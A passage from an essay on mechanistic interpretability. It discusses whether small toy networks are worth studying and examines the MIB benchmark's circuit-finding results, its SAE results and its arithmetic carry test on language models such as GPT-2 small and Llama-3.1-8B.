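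The same argument implies that researchers should fully understand small models first. If ARC can't fully explain a 432-weight network in AlgZoo, an explanation of a behaviour in a model with billions of weights must be held to a much lower standard. Such an explanation may be good enough for many purposes, but researchers can't tell how much it leaves out without a complete one to compare it with. This doesn't mean that every researcher should wait for a complete explanation, and the results on addition show that understanding a small network thoroughly needn't reveal how a large one works.

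*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique of the pragmatic approach, argues that interpretability research takes extra resources but has to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals. In this view, projects then survive by improving a score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin as examples.

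This is a fair objection to judging all research by its immediate use, but the same argument would justify almost any project. Defenders of a particular toy task still need to say what researchers could learn from it that they couldn't learn more easily elsewhere.

### Testing methods on ordinary language models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) is meant to compare methods without relying on toy networks. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. GPT-2 small gets 92% of the IOI prompts right but at most 9% of the prompts in any other task, so the benchmark can compare it with the larger models only on IOI.

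Even on IOI, a model's score depends on what counts as success. Llama-3.1-8B gets only 69% when it has to produce the correct name, possibly because it often continues with another sensible word. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for GPT-2 small, whereas Wang and colleagues found 99.3% when they checked only which of the two names the model preferred.

One part of the benchmark tests methods that find circuits. It measures how much of the model's behaviour a circuit *C* preserves:

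$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *N* is the full model, ∅ is the model with every component ablated, and *m* is the difference between the logits of two competing answers. A circuit that behaves like the full model has *f* = 1. The researchers calculate *f* for ten circuit sizes and average its distance from 1, so a method can't score well just because it works at one size.

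Without a known mechanism, nobody can check which connections in these models truly belong to the circuit. The researchers therefore added one small network with a built-in IOI circuit, in the style of InterpBench. The table shows the IOI results for GPT-2 small and this network:

| Method | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour (lower is better) | Ranking of true connections in the built network (higher is better) |
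|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (activations) | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Patching each connection gave the best score on GPT-2 but did worse than chance at finding the true connections in the built network. The researchers used fewer examples for this slow method, which may explain part of the failure, and one artificial network isn't much evidence. Still, the four methods scored almost the same on GPT-2 and very differently on the built network. A circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour can apparently be weak evidence that the method used to find it identifies the right connections.

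The other part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a particular variable in a model's activations. The best method used a proposed algorithm to help learn directions, while SAE features did no better than individual neurons. The benchmark alone can't show why SAEs did badly, because nobody knows the models' true features. *SynthSAEBench* offers some evidence, because its SAEs failed even though every true feature was a direction.

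Arithmetic shows the problem most clearly. The researchers assumed that models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. If so, changing the carry in 17 + 25 from 1 to 0 should change the answer from 42 to 32. No method found a carry variable in Gemma-2 that worked better than chance, and the best result in Llama was 66%. The published rule also wrongly sets the carry to 1 only if the last digits add up to more than 10, so it misses pairs that add up to exactly 10, such as 3 and 7. If the code does the same, it mislabels 9 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits.

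The low scores could mean that the methods failed to find the carry, or that the models don't use one. A model could add 17 and 25 without a separate carry by moving 25 steps on from 17 around a circle with period 100, which leads to 42. Testing the methods on a network with a built-in carry would show whether they can find one, but not whether Llama has one.
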